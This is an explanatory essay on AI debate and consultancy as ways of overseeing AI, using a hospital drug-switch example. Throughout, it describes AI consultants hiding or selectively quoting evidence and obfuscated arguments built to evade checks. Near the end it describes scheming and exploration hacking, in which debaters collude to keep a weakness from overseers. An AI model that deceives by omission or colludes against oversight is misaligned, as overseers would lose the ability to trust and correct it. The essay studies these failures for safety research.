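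A judge who paid attention to what the dishonest debater avoids would do much better. A single failed condition would prove the switch unsafe, so an opponent who spends every turn on irrelevant facts probably has no failed condition to show. Milgrom and Roberts found this mixture of competition and scepticism necessary in some settings. It works only if the judge knows that one failed condition would prove the switch unsafe and trusts the opponent to have checked all ten.

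The second kind of question uses exclusive-or, which equals 1 if an odd number of conditions hold and 0 if an even number do, so each condition that holds reverses the answer. Real disputes can resemble this, as when the cheaper drug distorts a test, but the laboratory is replacing the test, but the replacement has the same problem. If the judge gives each condition an even chance of holding, the judge's belief stays at 50% until the last condition is revealed. When there are too many conditions for one debater to reveal, the best either debater can do is answer ½, which is off by ½ whether the truth is 0 or 1.

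If the judge thinks that each condition is unlikely to hold, the judge's belief swings back and forth instead. With ten conditions and a 1% chance for each, the judge starts with a 9% belief that the answer is 1. As the debaters reveal, one at a time, conditions that do hold, that belief goes to 92%, then 7%, then 93%. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement, which would expose this problem but not the version with even chances, in which the judge's opinion never moves.

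The third kind of question allows stalling. Kovařík and Carey take an ordinary question f and multiply it by a function S(x, y), which is 0 if x = 1 and y ≠ 1, and 1 otherwise. x = 1 represents an unlikely problem, and y = 1 represents an equally unlikely fix for it. The judge has no reason to think about either at the start. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, perhaps that the drug's manufacturer failed an inspection, the judge's belief in the switch falls sharply. The honest debater must then use a turn to show that the manufacturer has since corrected the fault. A question can contain many such problems, and a fix may take several facts to establish, so that each of the dishonest debater's turns uses up several of the honest one's. If the fix takes four facts and each debater has four turns, one true but misleading remark can occupy the honest debater for the whole debate.

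Reversing the speaking order doesn't reliably catch these failures. Let δ be the gap between the judge's beliefs under the two orders when both debaters play as well as possible. Kovařík and Carey's results imply that the worst possible error is at least δ/2, so a large gap means the error can be large. But for the conjunction, and for exclusive-or with even chances, δ is zero and the judge still gets the answer wrong.

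### How much the undisclosed facts could matter

Debate does better if the features are independent pieces of evidence, like separate people's answers to a questionnaire. This means that a judge who already knew the true answer to the question being debated could learn nothing about one feature from the others. Kovařík and Carey think independence is often a reasonable approximation for weighing pros and cons, for example when choosing a car. It would be a poor approximation for two drawbacks that are harmless separately but serious together.

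With independent evidence, it is convenient to write the judge's belief p as log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A belief of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a belief of 80% has log-odds of ln 4, or about 1.39. The strength of feature j as evidence that the switch is safe is

ev_j = ln( P(w_j | safe) / P(w_j | unsafe) )

By Bayes' rule, the judge adds this number to the current log-odds. Features with positive values help one debater, and those with negative values help the other. Each debater does best by revealing the N strongest features that help it, whatever the opponent does.

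If each debater reveals its strongest features first, the judge can work out a limit on how much the undisclosed ones could matter:

1. Suppose K features bear on the question. The debaters have revealed 2N of them, so K − 2N remain.
2. Look at the strength of the last feature each debater revealed, and call the larger of the two s.
3. No remaining feature can be stronger than s, because the debater it helps would have revealed it earlier.
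4. In the worst case, all the remaining features point the same way. Together they can then move the log-odds by at most s(K − 2N).

Suppose that K = 10, N = 4 and s = 0.3, and that the judge ends the debate with a belief of 80%. Two features remain undisclosed, and together they can move the log-odds by at most 0.6. The log-odds given every feature therefore lie between 0.79 and 1.99, which corresponds to a belief between about 69% and 88%. The actual error will often be smaller, because undisclosed features on opposite sides partly cancel.

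Similar reasoning can show when to end a debate early. Suppose the two answers are "safe" and "unsafe", the judge is at 65% for "safe" after two rounds out of four, and the losing debater's second feature had a strength of 0.2. That debater's two remaining features can lower the log-odds by at most 0.4, from 0.62 to 0.22, which would still leave the judge at 55% for "safe". Further rounds can't change the winner, though they might still change how close the judge gets to the truth.

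Debaters who know how many turns they will get have no particular reason to present their strongest features first, because only the total counts. They would have a reason if the judge might stop the debate after any round.

The bigger difficulty is K. The table keeps everything in the first example the same except the number of relevant features.

| Relevant features (K) | Features not revealed | Where an 80% belief could truly lie |
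|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 80% |
| 10 | 2 | 69% to 88% |
| 14 | 6 | 40% to 96% |
| 20 | 12 | 10% to 99% |

In every row, the judge hears the same eight features and ends up equally confident. To know which row applies, the overseer has to know K, the number of considerations that bear on the question, and an overseer who can't list them usually doesn't know how many there are. Repeated searches can estimate K but can't guarantee an upper limit.

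Kovařík and Carey have another result that doesn't need K. It applies if the overseer knows that the features' importance falls quickly enough down the list, with feature i able to change the answer by at most L/2ⁱ. Each turn reveals only one binary digit of a feature, but after N rounds the debate's answer is still within L/2^⌊√N⌋ of the truth, where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. After 16 rounds, the error is at most L/16. The hospital would need to know in advance how quickly importance falls, but a drug's effect on a blood test could be far down anyone's list and still determine the right answer.

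Step 3 of the derivation also assumes that the debaters know every feature. If neither has read the laboratory report, the blood test is among the undisclosed features, and its strength could be far greater than s. Kovařík and Carey's bounds apply to debaters who see the whole world, though they suggest extending the model to debaters who see only part of it.

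## Consultancy and debate over a story the judge has not read

Kovařík and Carey's judge hears only the features that two debaters choose to reveal. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) put human judges in much the same position in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The judges answered a question about a short story they had not read, relying on people who had read it and might be arguing for the wrong answer.

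The stories were old science fiction, averaging about 27,700 characters, and judges could almost never guess the answers from general knowledge. Most people who had looked at the story for 45 seconds got the questions wrong, while everyone with unlimited time got them right. The judge saw the correct answer and a tempting wrong one. The 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team and six of the researchers.

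A debate went as follows:

1. The judge reads the question and both answers, and gives each answer a probability.
2. Two debaters, whom the researchers have assigned opposite answers, write opening speeches without seeing each other's.
3. The judge asks questions and updates the probabilities, and the debaters reply in turn.
4. After each round, the judge decides whether to continue.

Each speech could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software verified the quotations, highlighted them and showed where in the story they came from, so debaters could lie in their own words but couldn't invent a quotation. In consultancy, one person argued for an answer, which was wrong half the time, and had twice the space.

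The judge's score was

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. One who continues three times and ends at 90% scores −0.30 if that answer is right and −3.47 if it is wrong. The penalty for continuing matters because a judge with endless patience could eventually get the debaters to reveal the whole story.

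Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0, and revealed 3.5% of the story, compared with 5.8% in consultancies. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges need less proof in a debate because a claim becomes more believable when an informed opponent has had the chance to refute it and hasn't. Judges were thus more accurate in debates despite seeing less of the story, much as Irving and colleagues had expected.

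With GPT-4 as debater and consultant and people still judging, accuracy did not differ detectably between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). GPT-4 was poor at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a human consultant did. It was also a poor opponent in debates, where about a third of the text it quoted repeated earlier quotations. Because GPT-4 is a 2023 model that was bad at hiding evidence, we can learn little from these results about how consultancy would work with a model that is good at it.

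### Evidence that never reached the judge

Michael and colleagues read every human session in which the judge chose wrongly and recorded the causes. A session could have several causes. The table gives the most relevant causes as shares of the mistakes in each protocol.

| Cause of the mistake | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | 52% | Not applicable |
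| Person defending the right answer did not present important evidence | 20% | 46% |
| Judge missed a clear argument for the right answer | 20% | 38% |
| Dishonest side appealed to a false intuition | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after a single round | 8% | 25% |

There were only about 25 mistakes in each protocol, so the 52% stands for 13 consultancies and the 46% for 11 debates.

When there is an opponent, the judge doesn't have to extract the evidence, but the opponent has to notice it. In those 11 debates, a debater who had the whole story, wanted to win and often had competitive debating experience still failed to use an important passage. At the hospital, Bob could have the laboratory report open and not realise that the hospital relies on the test it mentions. Michael and colleagues hope that more skilful debaters would make fewer such mistakes, but add that dishonest debaters would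 become more skilful too.

In about 14% of all consultancies, the judge reached a wrong verdict partly because they couldn't extract some of the evidence. In about 7% of all debates, the judge reached a wrong verdict partly because the honest debater failed to present some of it. The true rates of omission are probably higher, because the researchers examined only the sessions with wrong verdicts, and a judge choosing between two answers can easily be right without having seen the decisive passage.

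### Asking for the missing words

Questioning sometimes got the evidence out of a dishonest consultant. One consultancy concerned *Muck Man*, a story in which doctors alter people's bodies to suit other planets. The question was about the main benefit of becoming one of these "changelings". The consultant had to argue that it was superhuman powers, but the right answer was efficient labour and shorter prison sentences.

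The consultant began with a fragment about the greater "advantages of changeling bodies" and later quoted descriptions of people adapted for gliding and jumping. After several rounds, the judge's probability for superhuman powers reached 75%. But the position numbers showed a gap between two of the quotations, and the judge asked the consultant to fill it.

- The consultant's reply included a law that let convicts exchange five years of their sentence for one year as a changeling. The probability fell to 65%.
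- The judge asked for the words that came just before the law. The consultant supplied the beginning and end of the passage and left out the middle. The probability fell to 40%.
- The judge demanded the whole passage. The missing words were "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling", and the probability fell to 10%.

This took nine speeches from the consultant, but the judge still scored roughly −0.6, well above the −1 for an immediate guess. Michael and colleagues call the outcome atypical. Judges in human consultancies scored −1.24 on average, worse than if they had guessed at the start.

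A judge who tried similar tactics on *The Cool War* failed. In that story, a Soviet spy called Pashkov sells weapons to two Cubans because he wants scapegoats for his own plans. The consultant argued instead that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge insisted on verified quotations, asked what an opponent would cite, and requested the first and last 500 characters of the story. The most useful clue was an invoice for ammunition in a stolen car, which incriminated the Cubans. The consultant quoted the passage about their arrest but stopped about fifty words before the line about the invoice. The judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence and said, "I think evidence could be being hidden here". In a debate on the same question between two copies of GPT-4, both quoted the line, and the judge chose correctly.

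Both judges suspected that something was missing, but only the judge of *Muck Man* knew where to look. In principle, either could have asked the consultant to read out the whole story, since a story is finite. At 500 characters per speech, a story of average length would take about 56 speeches and incur a penalty of 2.8 points.

The hospital could use the method by logging every document the AI opens and asking for the text around each quotation. The surrounding text would reveal if the AI had quoted a favourable finding and left out the caveat in the next sentence. If the log showed that the AI had opened a laboratory report and quoted nothing from it, the hospital would have a good reason to read the report.

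### Letting the consultant choose a side

Akbir Khan and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2024 with AI debaters and AI judges. According to Quanta Magazine, judges were right 76% of the time after debates between models optimised for persuasion, and 54% of the time without debate. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, Michael (2024) reports that judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Better consultants made judges less accurate, but the AI judge was flawed because it believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A follow-up with a better-calibrated judge still found that accuracy improved significantly with more persuasive models only in debate.

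The flaw matters because of how the researchers set up consultancy. A judge who believes the consultant 90% of the time, whatever it argues, is right in only half the cases if the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

If the consultant chooses its own answer and is right 75% of the time, the same judge is right in 70% of cases:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

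The judge is no better at spotting errors in the second case. Accuracy rises only because the consultant is wrong less often. Michael and colleagues intended their version as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which people can't tell true answers from false ones and so reward whatever sounds true.

*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposes letting the AI choose its answer, even if it might be scheming (behaving well in training so that it can pursue its own aims later). Training must reward the AI for making its answer and justification as convincing as possible. If the truth is usually easiest to argue for, an AI trained this way should usually choose it.

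Whether the hospital's AI would then mention the blood test depends on what the judge finds convincing. If the AI could make the judge 80% confident in the switch by leaving out the test, or 90% confident in waiting by showing the laboratory report, it would show the report. But if the judge is eager to save money and would become 95% confident in the switch without seeing the report, the AI would do better to leave it out. Open consultancy is a fairer baseline, but it gives nobody a reason to argue against the AI's chosen answer.

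Khan objected that non-expert judges will struggle to tell truth from lies when they hear only one side. An AI can make a plausible case that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge might accept either case alone, but in a debate the judge has to compare them.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested open consultancy with AI judges and found the judges equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. They also tested "open debate", in which one debater defends the answer it chose and another argues against it. Judges did slightly worse than in open consultancy when that answer was right, but much better when it was wrong. However, as Roger pointed out in a comment on the Alignment Forum, the consultants had not been trained to be convincing, so the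 experiment did not test Roger's proposal.

### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues used nine tasks. In three, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, and the judge was more accurate with debate than when answering alone. But judges did better than with debate when they read the article themselves. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. On these tasks, debate gave little or no advantage over answering alone.

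Debate helps less when the judge can read the story, because much of its benefit with a hidden story comes from showing the judge evidence. A judge who hasn't read the story starts out close to guessing, and even a clumsy debater can help by quoting the right paragraph. If the judge can read that paragraph without help, a debater can only point out something the judge overlooked or couldn't work out. This can still help, as Elasky and colleagues found with programs and puzzles when the critic was better than the judge at checking solutions.

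Partial access can have a similar effect. Michael and colleagues describe two experiments from 2022 in which judges had 90 seconds to skim the passage before reading short debates. The debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy, perhaps because the judges learned as much from skimming as from the arguments. The debaters also had little opportunity to answer criticism, so the difference in access may not fully explain the result.

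For the hospital, the hidden-story results are most relevant if the AI found the laboratory report in a search that nobody can repeat. If the report is already in the hospital's files, it may be better to have someone read them.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Most judges of the science fiction stories began with no view, and 91% of the debates started with probabilities between 45% and 55%. The hospital's overseer, however, would probably like to save money and might expect the AI to be right.

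In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who had reason to trust an AI. They told 192 participants that it was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions, which covered law, medicine and Lojban. Participants could question it freely, and half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers. Participants were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better to accept every AI answer. Reading both arguments didn't significantly improve overall accuracy, but it helped when the AI was wrong.

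In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer even though the AI had first given the wrong one. In 40 of these, they had caught the AI in a contradiction, pieced the answer together by asking in several ways, or both. An AI that consistently leaves out the blood test can do so without contradicting itself, so this kind of questioning might not expose the omission.

In a second study, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each of the AI's answers online. Half also received a list of questions the AI had written to help them check its answer. For every wrong answer, experts thought at least one of the listed questions would probably lead a non-expert in the right direction. But the list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. After their research, both groups were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Likewise, an overseer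 given six questions to look into, one of them about blood tests, might spend the time confirming the other five.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These participants judged factual claims after a debate or a consultancy, in which the AI advisers had access to reference sources. In 140 consultancies, the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Only 49% of these judges were still right at the end. In another 90, the judge and the consultant began with the same wrong answer, so neither had a reason to bring up the contrary evidence, and only 19% of the judges corrected their answer. Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, by 15.2 points for those with mainstream views and 4.7 for sceptics,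 though the second difference could be chance.

A later experiment did not use hidden sources. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about scientific and technological developments that few of them would know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in debates and one side in consultancies, giving three short speeches per side. The table compares the human results.

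| Study | What the judge lacked | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | The story | About 50% → 84% | About 50% → 74% |
| Rahman and colleagues | The reference sources | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge of the subject | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The 16-point rise in the last row probably overstates the benefit of debate, because the debate group happened to start well below 50% and some of its improvement may be a return towards chance. The gap of about nine points between the two final figures is a safer estimate. It is still encouraging that debate helped people who lacked knowledge rather than access to a document.

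Combining the votes of several judges, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy. Voting can correct individual misreadings, but if all the judges read the same debate and neither debater mentions the blood test, it can't make up for the omission.

AI judges were less reliable. With no instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Using debate in training requires far more verdicts than people can provide, so a developer would need an AI judge and would have to test that particular judge before relying on it.

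### Questioning one model as a proof

The judge of *Muck Man* succeeded through persistence and luck. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, ask when questioning a single AI can give a guarantee. They borrow from interactive proofs, a part of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it doesn't trust. In their example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before the conversation, the organiser writes down all J requirements that the schedule must meet, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap. The review then goes as follows:

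1. The organiser picks a requirement at random and asks the AI for the relevant entries.
2. The organiser compares them with the original records. If the check fails, the organiser rejects the claim.
3. If it passes, the organiser multiplies an evidence score, which starts at 1, by 1/(1 − c/J). Here c is a lower limit on the chance that the organiser carries out a check correctly.
4. The organiser accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ.

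If the schedule has a conflict, the chance of accepting it is at most δ, however cleverly the AI answers, because persuasion can't change the result of a comparison with the records.

The guarantee can take many checks. With 100 requirements, c = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, each passed check multiplies the score by only 1/0.991, so the organiser needs 332 of them. Going through the whole list twice would take 200 checks and, if the organiser's slips were independent, would miss a conflict only 1% of the time. Random checks are more useful when the list is too long to finish and a false claim would violate many of its requirements.

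A longer review is also more likely to reject a true claim, because one mistake is enough for a rejection. If the organiser gets each check right 99.9% of the time, 299 passes are enough, but a schedule without conflicts is guaranteed only a 74% chance of getting through all of them, even if the AI always supplies the right entries.

When a judge follows a suspicion, as the judge of *Muck Man* did, the answer counts as evidence under these rules only if the question had a known chance of exposing a false claim. Zhang and colleagues suggest mixing questions based on suspicion with random checks. The judge could have added such checks by asking for random passages, since the story contains all the passages to choose from. But the hospital has no complete list of considerations to draw from, and random checks of price, efficacy, side effects and supply would all pass.

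Zhang and colleagues report simulations, with no human participants, in which one AI freely questioned another without the random checks. On GPQA Diamond, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong initial answers without revision, and 67% of its correct ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and only 25% of the correct ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the questioner may have lacked the knowledge to challenge the harder claims. An overseer who knows less than the AI would have the same difficulty.

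### What the two answers give away

The judge of *Muck Man* had help that the hospital's overseer lacks. One of the two answers mentioned prison sentences, so the judge knew that prison might matter before the consultant wrote anything. This probably made it easier to see the significance of a passing phrase about the main character's "case", which led the judge to ask whether changelings were mostly prisoners. The hospital's overseer would have similar help if asked to choose between switching now and waiting because of a blood test.

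Judges also knew that the story settled the question and that the debaters had all of it. They could therefore treat a gap in the evidence as suspicious, like the buyers in Li and Schipper's experiments who knew which attribute the seller had left out. The judge of *The Cool War* could not have predicted an invoice in a stolen car, but knew to look for evidence of Pashkov's motive. These experiments show that people can recover hidden evidence of a kind they expect, but not that a judge would discover a kind that had never occurred to anyone on the judge's side. The later experiments don't show this either, since they also gave people two answers to choose from.

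In one debate, the question asked for the specialities of two doctors. In the story they are medicine and surgery, but the only answers on offer were "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown". In the first speech, the debater for "Blood, Brain" said that neither answer was correct and quoted the passage that proved it. The judge now had the decisive fact but could not choose an answer that matched it, so had to guess what the question's author had been thinking. The judge chose "Unknown", which counted as correct.

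A better test for the hospital's purposes would first ask judges to list everything they would want to know about a decision. Researchers would keep only the cases in which a decisive fact was on nobody's list, and let the AIs propose their own answers. They would then count how often that fact came up in consultancy and in debate, including sessions in which the judge decided correctly without it.

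## Arguments too large for an opponent to search

The honest debaters in the short-story experiments could have found the decisive passage by reading more carefully. Some arguments, however, are so long that an opponent may be sure the conclusion is wrong and still have no practical way to find the flawed step.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports this problem in tests where people debated physics questions. The researchers had already changed the rules to stop several simpler tricks. To prevent evasion, debaters had to state separate claims, and the debate continued on one of them. To stop debaters from changing what they meant, an opponent could question a saved copy of the debater that had not seen the rest of the debate. If one debater's claims were all true but misleading, the other could argue about whether they supported the answer.

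That last rule helps against omissions. Bob can accept everything Alice says about the cheaper drug's price, efficacy, side effects and supply, and argue that it doesn't justify the switch, but he has to know why it doesn't.

### Sure that something is wrong, but not where

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the remaining problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding the primes that divide it is far harder. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She picks a number X and splits her claim in two:

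1. No prime below X divides it.
2. No prime between X and the number itself divides it.

Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. If he could reliably tell, he could repeat the process on ever narrower ranges until he found a factor. In the prime-counting example from the original debate proposal, Bob could recount each half and see which count was wrong. Here he can only guess, so with each further split, the claim he picks is less likely to be false.

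Bob's argument also has two steps, that a certain lemma is true and that it guarantees the result of the quick test. Alice can reply that one of these steps must be wrong, though she can't say which. The judge therefore hears the same objection to both arguments. Any step of Bob's argument that the judge checks will be correct, but so will almost any step of Alice's.

Barnes and Christiano call Alice's argument an obfuscated argument. They don't think this one would defeat debate, because Bob could explain that factoring is much harder than checking a proof, so his failure to find the flaw means little. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. One honest argument had about 30 steps when less than half of it had been written out. Where its branches ended, the two sides' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points, so the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to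 favour the honest side.

They also show how to construct such arguments. Suppose F is false and Alice has to defend it. She picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and claims both that A is true and that A implies F. The first claim is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true, so Bob can be certain that exactly one is false without knowing which. Alice can then split each claim in the same way, using new statements, to get four claims of which one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

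### A thousand factors that make no difference

A large argument can also hide an omission. Suppose the hospital requires Alice to claim that nothing else bears on the switch, so that Bob has something to refute. She supports the claim by listing a thousand other factors and explaining in a sentence why each one makes no difference. Her explanations are correct for every factor except laboratory tests.

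Bob has figures showing that hospitals made more treatment errors after switching to the cheaper drug. He is confident that something on the list matters, but he can't tell from the figures which factor it is. If he can challenge only one factor, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing laboratory tests. Going through the list in random order, he would need about 500 checks on average to reach it.

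If Bob loses whenever he can't point to the flaw, the judge will accept Alice's list despite the omission. But if the judge accepts Bob's word that there is a flaw somewhere, he can defeat a list that has no errors. The flaw is even harder to find if it involves two drawbacks that are harmless separately but serious together. Every sentence on Alice's list could then be true, and Bob would have to find the right pair among 499,500.

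Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust a large argument only if a random search would be likely to expose a flaw in it. This could be because the argument is small enough to search, or because it would take many flaws to overturn it.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give Bob an easier job. He doesn't have to find the flaw, only to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. Slightly simplified, the debate goes as follows:

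1. Alice, the prover, states an answer. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that it is right.
2. Alice splits her answer into a few smaller claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of these claims being true or false, which also fixes a probability for each claim.
4. Alice picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
5. Alice splits that claim, and Bob gives probabilities for the new parts. If these imply a different probability for the claim than Bob gave before, Alice gains if she predicted the direction of the change and loses if she predicted the opposite.
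6. They continue until they reach a claim that the judge can check directly.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. In the final round, her payoff is

s × (v − p)

where p is Bob's probability for the last claim, v is 1 if the judge finds the claim true and 0 if not, and s is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right".

Suppose Alice claims that the switch will cause no problems in any of four departments. Bob is sure it will cause a problem in exactly one, but neither of them knows which. He gives Alice's overall claim a probability of 0% and the claim about each department 75%. These figures are consistent because the problem is equally likely to be in any of the four. Alice picks a department, and the judge investigates it.

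| Alice says that 75% is | Payoff if the claim is true (3 in 4) | Payoff if the claim is false (1 in 4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | +0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Too high | −0.25 | +0.75 | 0 |

Alice gains nothing on average from an argument whose flaw she can't locate. This also holds for the thousand factors if Bob gives each claim 99.9%. If Alice knows that the problem is in the laboratory, she does best by picking that claim and saying "too high", which earns her 0.75 and leads the judge to the flaw in her own argument.

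The main theorem shows that if Alice is honest, can answer every smaller claim and has an argument that is not too delicate, her expected payoff is at least a known amount, whatever Bob does. It also shows that for any strategy Alice uses, some strategy for Bob limits her average payoff to roughly that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but the gap is manageable if each split has only a few parts. The bound on his work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. This factor is 4,096 for four parts and about a billion for ten.

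The theorem guarantees that a good enough Bob exists, but not that training will find him. The proof builds him step by step using the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. It also assumes that Alice settles on a strategy and Bob then adapts to it, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training Bob several times for each update to Alice.

Bob can also no longer point to what was left out. In the original game, he could cite the laboratory report, but here he can only give probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol lacks the original game's exchange of arguments and counterarguments. Bob's probabilities may lead the hospital to decide against the switch without anyone learning about the blood test.

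### When an argument is too delicate

The theorem requires that the argument not be too delicate, a condition called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the whole has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. When ρ is low, a small chance of error in each part leads to only a small chance of error in the whole. The 2025 version of the paper defined stability differently, which caused an error in the main theorem, and the 2026 version corrects that error.

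Suppose Alice argues that most studies, 60 of 90, find that patients do no worse on the cheaper drug. At least 15 of those 60 must be wrong to overturn her majority. If exactly 15 are wrong, and the errors are equally likely to be in any of the 60, her majority is certain to be overturned even though each study has only a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong, so ρ = 4.

| Alice's argument | What would overturn it | ρ |
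|---|---|---|
| 60 of 90 studies support the drug | 15 of the 60 are wrong | 4 |
| 50 of 99 studies support the drug | Any one of the 50 is wrong | 50 |
| None of 1,000 other factors matters | Any one of the 1,000 matters | 1,000 |

Stability limits how well a dishonest Bob can hide an error. Suppose Alice is right and Bob gives her answer a probability of 0%, an error of 100 percentage points. If ρ = 4, he must be wrong by at least 25 points about one of the parts, and Alice can pick that part. The protocol multiplies the stakes by ρ at each level, so Alice wins more when she catches Bob than she lost earlier.

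Bob can be wrong by 100 points about the whole while being wrong by only 0.1 points about each of the thousand factors. If the protocol is set for ρ = 4 and Alice splits her claim once, a stable argument guarantees her a payoff of 1/16. Against Bob's errors here, she gets only 0.001, even though everything on her list is true. An overseer who required 1/16 would reject her argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol can't distinguish a true argument of this kind from a false one.

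The claim that nothing else matters is this kind of argument. Alice could group the factors by splitting her claim into four parts, each part into four more, and so on. Five levels would cover 1,024 factors, with ρ = 4 at every level. But her guaranteed payoff would shrink to 1/4,096, and the overseer would need on the order of a thousand debates to learn anything, which is no better than going through the list.

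The hospital would do better with the argument from 90 studies. Patients' results reflect every effect of the drug, including those nobody thought to list, so a study can be evidence about an omitted factor even if the factor was never identified.

### Checking a part at random

Li and colleagues propose a simpler protocol for the same kinds of argument:

1. Alice states an answer, splits it into parts and says which parts are true. Everyone has agreed beforehand on how the parts combine, and Alice loses if they don't add up to her answer.
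2. Bob calculates how sensitive the argument is. If it is more sensitive than the rules allow, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a part at random, giving more weight to parts that matter more, and Alice splits it in turn.
4. At the bottom, the judge checks one claim. Alice wins if she was right about it.

Sensitivity is the same number as ρ. If Alice's answer is wrong and its sensitivity is 4, Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a part she is wrong about. For the 60 favourable studies, he picks one at random. He doesn't need to know which are flawed or how likely each is to be flawed.

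With three levels of splitting, the chance of catching a wrong answer in one debate is at least 1 in 64, so 191 independent debates would catch it with 95% probability. If every split had 90 parts, checking everything would mean looking at 729,000 claims.

Prover-estimator debate rewards honesty on average over many questions, as long as Bob adapts to Alice. Li and colleagues prove that their protocol works on each individual question and that honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier.

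They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if judges' answers are its only source of information about the lowest-level claims. If any of a thousand separate factors could overturn the recommendation, Bob will therefore need about a thousand checks, however the questions are chosen, unless he already knows where to look.

The protocol still assumes that an honest Alice can answer every part and that the judge is right about the claim at the bottom. For omissions, the most demanding assumption is that true answers to the parts settle the whole question, and that people can verify this. If Alice splits "the switch is safe" into claims about price, efficacy, side effects and supply, the rules should reject the split because it leaves out blood tests. But someone has to notice the omission, and the hospital's overseer is no better able to do so here than when writing a checklist.

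### What has to hold outside the protocol

Even a perfect protocol is only one part of the case for trusting an AI. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe the other parts in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI that does research for an AI company in a datacentre with no outside connection. The AI works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, and then its developers reset the datacentre.

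The case rests on four claims, each of which an omission could undermine:

| Claim | How an omission could undermine it |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the AIs to debate well | Neither AI finds the missing point, or one finds it and holds it back |
| Debating well means being correct | The flaw is too hard to locate, or the judge doesn't see why it matters |
| The AI behaves in use as it did in training | The AI discloses the point only while training lasts |
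| The setting can tolerate occasional mistakes | A single missing point leads to serious harm |

For the third claim, Buhl and colleagues propose continuing the debates and retraining while the AI is in use. The fourth claim limits their case to settings where only many bad actions would cause a disaster. The hospital's purchase might not qualify, because one omission could affect every patient who takes the test.

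Another gap is specific to omissions. Before using a paper, the developers would hold several debates on questions such as whether it contains untrue claims. Buhl and colleagues note that these debates might miss a paper that is true but subtly misleading. Debating the AI's individual research decisions would reduce this risk somewhat. At the hospital, the debates would then cover why the AI didn't follow up the laboratory report, as well as whether its recommendation is accurate.

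Buhl and colleagues don't consider the overall argument strong with current techniques. The gaps that matter most here are exploration and errors by judges.

### Objections that neither AI tries

Training can only reward a debater for something it has tried. If Bob would bring up blood tests in one debate in 10,000, he has only about a 10% chance of being rewarded for it even once in 1,000 training debates about drug purchases. The theorems describe debaters who have already learned to play well, so they don't cover objections that neither AI ever tries.

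The debaters might also avoid an objection on purpose. In exploration hacking, a model doesn't try a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training won't reinforce it. For example, both debaters might keep quiet about the same weakness so that people never learn of it.

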